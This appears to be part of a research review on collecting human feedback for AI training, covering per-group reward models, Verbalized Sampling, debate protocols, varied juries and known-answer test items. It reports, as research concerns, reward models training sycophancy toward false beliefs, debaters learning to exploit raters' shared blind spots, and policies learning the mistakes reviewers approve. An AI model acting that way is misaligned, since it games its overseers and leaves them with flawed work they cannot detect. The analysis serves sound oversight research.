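When raters want different things, a developer can fit a separate reward model to each group. The pooled preference is then the sum of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size. In the 60/40 example, one reward model would favour method A and the other method B, and a user who likes algebra could get it every time. ElFadeel names two research methods that do this, MiCRo and VPL, and reports that the MiCRo paper proves a single reward model can't fit such a mixture without error, however many labels it is trained on.

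The post contains no measurements of how well either method works, but some drawbacks are easy to foresee. Each reward model has fewer labels to learn from, and the fewest labels come from the smallest groups, which are also the ones pooling serves worst. The system also has to work out which group a new user belongs to.

A greater risk is that groups differ in beliefs as well as tastes. The people who doubted vaccines and masks in the COVID-19 study would form a natural group based on their labels. A reward model fitted to that group could train the policy to confirm the group's false beliefs, which is sycophancy. Separate scores make sense when both answers are correct, as in a choice between counting and algebra, but a developer would need some other way to identify those cases.

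### Asking for several answers

The model can still produce some of the lost variety if it is prompted differently. People usually get more varied answers by raising the temperature, which makes the model choose unlikely words more often. When Lanchantin and colleagues tried this on the invented people, quality fell sharply.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, Verbalized Sampling, needs no training. The user asks for several answers at once, each with its probability. The idea is that a model that favors typical responses will answer a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but will answer a request for a range of jokes with a range. The table compares this method with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list. The results are averaged across models, except for the human ratings.

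| Measure | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety score, poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Variety score, stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Variety score, jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Variety rated by people (1 to 4), poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Variety rated by people, stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Variety rated by people, jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
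| Correct answers covered in 100 attempts | 10% | 64% | 67% |

For jokes and questions with many right answers, most of the gain comes from asking for a list. Including probabilities helps more with poems and stories, where people saw little or no extra variety in a plain list. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the correct answers to simple questions within 100 answers when asked for all of them, and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

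Verbalized Sampling also recovered some of the variety that Tulu had lost in preference training. The trained model's poems scored about 30% for variety with this method, compared with 10.8% with ordinary prompts and 45.4% for the base model. Training had therefore made many of the missing poems improbable, but the model could still produce them.

Listing several answers makes outputs longer, which takes more time and computing, and quality fell somewhat in smaller models. On the questions with many right answers, 96% of the listed answers were correct, compared with 100% of the answers the models gave one at a time. A person or reward model also still has to choose from the list, and if that choice favors the familiar answer, the others are lost again.

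## Collecting labels when raters err in the same direction

Developers can change how they collect labels, as well as correct a reward model or reword a prompt after raters have given them. Extra votes don't remove errors that raters share. Debate can make those errors more harmful, because a debater trained to win can learn to steer disputes to the questions that raters get wrong.

### One wrong answer in a tree of questions

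The safety case sketch by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving lists "good human input" among the conditions for debate to work. Human input matters because the theory behind debate starts from a long procedure that would reach a safe answer by splitting a question into smaller ones and asking people the smallest. Running the whole procedure would take too much work, so the judge settles only the last point in dispute, as in the prime-counting example.

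In this theory, a rater is a function H. For each question x, H(x) is a probability distribution over answers, since people don't always answer a question the same way. If H(x) puts 90% probability on a wrong answer, asking more people the same question only confirms the mistake, so the procedure has to use a different question.

In the gem problem, the claim that the chest holds 595 gems depends on three smaller claims:

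- There are 35 fewer rubies than the 175 diamonds, so there are 140 rubies.
- "Twice as many emeralds as rubies" means doubling the rubies, so there are 280 emeralds.
- 175, 140 and 280 add up to 595.

Suppose that most raters misread the comparison and think there are twice as many rubies as emeralds. Alice defends 595, the correct answer, and Bob attacks it. If Bob has learned about this mistake in training, he disputes the second claim every time and wins. He wins even if raters answer nearly all other small questions correctly, because he chooses which one they see.

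Longer arguments give Bob more to choose from. If an argument depends on n small claims, and raters are independently wrong about each with probability ε, the chance that they are wrong about at least one is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 1% chance (ε) of being bad, the chance that at least one is bad is 18% for 20 claims, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. An opponent who challenged one claim at random would find a bad one only 1% of the time.

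### Allowing for errors nobody can locate

Theorists at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have sketched a change to the rules of debate. They assume that raters are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice, one of the debaters, should then win only if her argument would hold up under any set of errors up to that size.

The new rule lets Bob mark questions on which he considers raters unreliable and replace their answers with anything he likes, as long as he marks no more than a share ε of the questions in μ. He can use this to correct raters' mistakes that would let a false claim through. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds up against errors on up to that share of questions.

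The drawback is that a debater can lose while defending a true claim. Bob can mark the question about emeralds and give a false answer, even if raters would have answered it correctly. Alice then needs an argument that doesn't depend on that one answer. She could ask about the comparison in three different ways and rely on the majority of the answers. One way is to ask how many emeralds there would be if the chest held one ruby. If Bob can mark only one of these questions, Alice still wins.

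The number of questions Bob can mark depends on μ, and this dependence is the proposal's weakest point. Suppose ε is 0.1% and μ covers a million questions people ordinarily receive. Bob can then mark 1,000 of them, more than enough to cover every wording Alice might try. A low error rate on ordinary questions also gives little assurance about the unusual ones that trained debaters might choose, since most of those could be among the 0.1% that raters get wrong.

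Developers could instead define μ as the questions that trained debaters actually put to raters, which developers can observe. But they would then have to assume that raters are rarely wrong on questions chosen by debaters who gain from their mistakes. Under either definition, the guarantee depends on the assumption about human error.

The list of Bob's markings would also be enormous. The suggested workaround is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once the question is set. The protocol asks Cliff one small question at a time, resets him after each, and checks on a sample from μ that he doesn't reject too many. This borrows from cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano proposed after finding that debaters could win by using ambiguous language, according to UK AISI's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*. However, Cliff may have to work out a great deal in advance, and it isn't clear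 that a model could.

Setting ε is also difficult because many of the questions have no answer key. Developers could pay teams of experts to answer a sample of questions slowly and carefully, then count how often ordinary raters disagree with them. They could also raise ε until debate stops producing useful work, then lower it slightly. This finds the largest error rate the system can tolerate, but raters may still make more errors than that. The proposal is theoretical and includes no experiments with people.

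### Juries and shared blind spots

Developers can also deal with shared errors by choosing raters who make different errors. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that developers need to amplify the human judgments on which training depends. They identify five bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgment, contested values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and limited expertise. A jury of varied raters could help with some of these. UK AISI raises as open questions whether developers should pool raters' answers, give confident answers more weight, or let raters confer before answering.

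The argument for a varied jury is that a majority vote corrects errors that most raters don't share. If three raters are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, their majority is wrong on only 2.8%, and if no two of them are ever wrong on the same question, the majority is never wrong.

A trained debater would still look for the 2.8% of claims that the independent jury gets wrong. An argument with 20 claims has an 88% chance of including at least one that a single rater gets wrong, and a 43% chance of including at least one that the jury gets wrong. A varied jury therefore reduces the errors that debaters can exploit but doesn't eliminate them.

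In the science debates, a majority's accuracy depended on what its members had believed beforehand, which supports part of this case. But the debaters were not trained to exploit those groups.

General research on groups offers mixed evidence on whether jurors should talk to one another. Carro and colleagues review work in which a few members spread misinformation to the rest of the group, but they also cite a 2019 study in which social influence made groups more accurate and less polarised.

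A varied jury can also disagree without anyone being wrong. *Jury Duty* (2026) compares LLM judges with human raters from the United States and China on culturally ambiguous material. Raters within each country were consistent with one another, but the two groups agreed with each other less than expected by chance. The LLM judges agreed with people more than the two groups agreed with each other, but this was due to their agreement with the Chinese raters. A jury vote on such items would mostly reflect how many jurors came from each country. The researchers recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately.

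### Mistakes that survive review

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, are more pessimistic about human review. They consider a future in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next AI system is safe, and people check their work. Some of the research tasks have no clear criteria for success, and people misjudge them in consistent ways. Training on human approval then removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss, even if the agents don't intend to deceive anyone.

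Suppose, for example, that a set of reports contains 100 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 80%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. They catch half of all errors at first. If training eliminates exactly the errors they catch, 20 obvious and 80 subtle ones remain. The total has halved, but reviewers would now catch only 32% of the remaining errors. If they measured progress by how few errors they found, they would overestimate the improvement.

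Real training can turn out worse, because a policy may learn to make more of the mistakes that raters approve, as Wen and colleagues' models did. Applying that result to safety research is an inference. Bowkis and colleagues support their case with argument and examples rather than an experiment.

They also expect AI mistakes to differ from the ones reviewers are used to. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. A person is unlikely to do that, so a reviewer may not think to check for it. Agents also produce more work than people can read closely.

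Splitting a hard question into smaller ones may not stop raters from erring in the same direction. The gem problem reduces to arithmetic, but a safety question might reduce to whether a particular experiment is relevant to a future model, which experts could disagree about. Splitting still helps if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say it is unknown how often this is true of safety research.

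They suggest choosing and training judges more carefully, and having agents point reviewers to the important decisions in their work. They also mention the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They expect these measures to help but not to be enough. That seems right for a safety assessment, where one undetected mistake could be catastrophic. Their insufficiency is a weaker objection to using them to label everyday answers, where developers can find and correct many mistakes later.

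### Checklists and research guidance

Liu and colleagues suggested evidence checklists for judges but did not test them. The closest test on people judging AI output is in *Confirmation Bias*, where Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave some participants guidance on what to check, but the guidance did not help.

One study recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Experts had verified the correct answers. For each question, participants gave a starting probability, read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate, then spent about 20 minutes researching online before giving a final one. They knew that the model was usually but not always right.

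Half the participants also received six research questions from GPT-4, written to help them check that specific answer. They were 73% accurate, compared with 74% for those without the questions. Scores varied little between people, so a benefit of more than a point or two is unlikely. GPT-4's answers were 75% accurate, so participants would have done at least as well by accepting every answer without research.

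Research made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, though it raised their confidence in right answers more. Many participants treated a failure to find contradicting evidence as support. One wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. The guidance reduced people's willingness to accept right answers but not wrong ones.

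Better checklists might still help. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions, and 55% of those it marked as high priority, would probably lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. A specialist might write more useful suggestions, and raters working in their own field might make better use of them. But the experiment shows that a plausible list of things to check isn't enough, particularly when it comes from the model under review.

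Recchia and colleagues also ran an earlier experiment in which 192 people could question a weaker model. Those who also saw one argument for each possible answer were 73% accurate, and the others were 69% accurate. Showing both sides may have helped a little, but neither group did better than the model alone, which was 75% accurate.

Explicit criteria have worked better for an LLM judge. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) used one to score when an AI facilitator spoke in a group discussion and what it contributed. With the first set of criteria, the judge's agreement with people was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance. Training on its scores taught the facilitator to intervene after a fixed number of turns, which none of the human raters had endorsed. A new two-stage set of criteria raised agreement to 0.70. The wording of criteria can therefore matter a lot to an LLM judge's accuracy,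 though the result doesn't show that the same criteria would improve human labels.

### Items with known answers

Developers can measure shared errors by mixing items with known answers into the set that raters label. This works only if the test shows which kinds of mistake raters make, because raters who make different kinds of mistake can have the same overall accuracy.

Suppose two raters each check 100 right and 100 wrong outputs. One accepts 80 of the right ones and 50 of the wrong ones. The other accepts 50 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Both are 65% accurate, but the first tends to approve and the second to reject. A group containing only raters like the first would reward many convincing mistakes.

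Overall accuracy can also make raters look better at supervision than they are. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model outperformed either one alone. On the factual questions, participants who answered correctly sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. The researchers suggest that people may have answered what they knew and otherwise trusted the model, although harder questions could have led to longer conversations and more errors.

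Suppose a rater knows 20% of the answers and would otherwise guess, giving 60% accuracy on two-choice questions. The model is right 75% of the time. If the rater accepts its answer whenever they don't know the answer themselves, their accuracy rises to 80%, higher than either alone. But they catch only one in five of the model's mistakes, and as questions get harder they may catch none. A developer should therefore report how many wrong outputs raters catch, and compare the raters' accuracy with the accuracy they would get by accepting every output.

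The test items also need to vary the cues that might mislead raters. If the correct answer is always the longer one, a rater who prefers longer answers will get a perfect score, so the longer or more confident answer should be wrong in half the items. But UK AISI points out that people find it hard to stay alert for rare failures, so a test in which half the items contain errors could overstate how many errors raters would catch at work.

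The main limitation is that developers most need human judgment on questions without known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing non-experts on tasks that experts can judge easily, or using completed research that is too recent for the model to have seen. Both methods provide difficult questions with known answers, but raters could still make different mistakes on questions that nobody has answered.

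### What to record with each label

The usual record of a prompt, a chosen output and a rejected one isn't enough to tell a shared bias from a reasonable preference. The extra records below would help, but the evidence for them varies.

| What to record | What it helps a developer find | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's belief before seeing the output | How far the output changed their mind | Recchia and colleagues and the human debate studies collected this |
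| Every output on the screen and its position | Effects of order or of the other options | Debate experiments, and older research on how people choose |
| Each person's vote and group | Disagreement that a majority label hides | Studies comparing people with LLM judges |
| The evidence that decided the choice | Whether the rater checked a fact or relied on an impression | Participants' explanations in human experiments |
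| Time taken | Possible haste or difficulty | An open question in UK AISI's agenda |

It is important to record every output the rater saw, because people's preference between two options can change when a third is present, even if the third should be irrelevant. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists this among the known distortions in human judgment and notes that researchers have rarely applied this work to open-ended text. If a rater saw four answers and only two were recorded, such an effect would be impossible to find.

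The facilitator experiment shows the value of keeping individual votes. Four people judged each of 50 decisions, and the revised LLM judge agreed with the panel on 80% of them. All ten disagreements were on decisions where the people were split, meaning no three of them had made the same choice. With only one label per decision, these disagreements would have looked like ordinary errors by the judge.

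*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) argues that criteria can hide how differently individual raters apply them. Asking raters for a reason could reveal these differences, but a reason written after the choice may justify it rather than explain what caused it. It would be more useful to ask for the line, quotation or test result that decided the choice, and to let raters say they found none. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, this would have separated people who had confirmed an answer from those who had only failed to disprove it. The experiment did not test whether asking would also make people more accurate.

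Time is the hardest of these records to interpret. A quick choice may be careless or sensible. UK AISI cites research suggesting that people should spend little time on very easy choices and on very hard ones, where more thought may not help. Filtering out fast labels could therefore remove good judgments. Slow labels don't always reflect careful checking either, since 20 minutes of research often left people more certain of a wrong answer.
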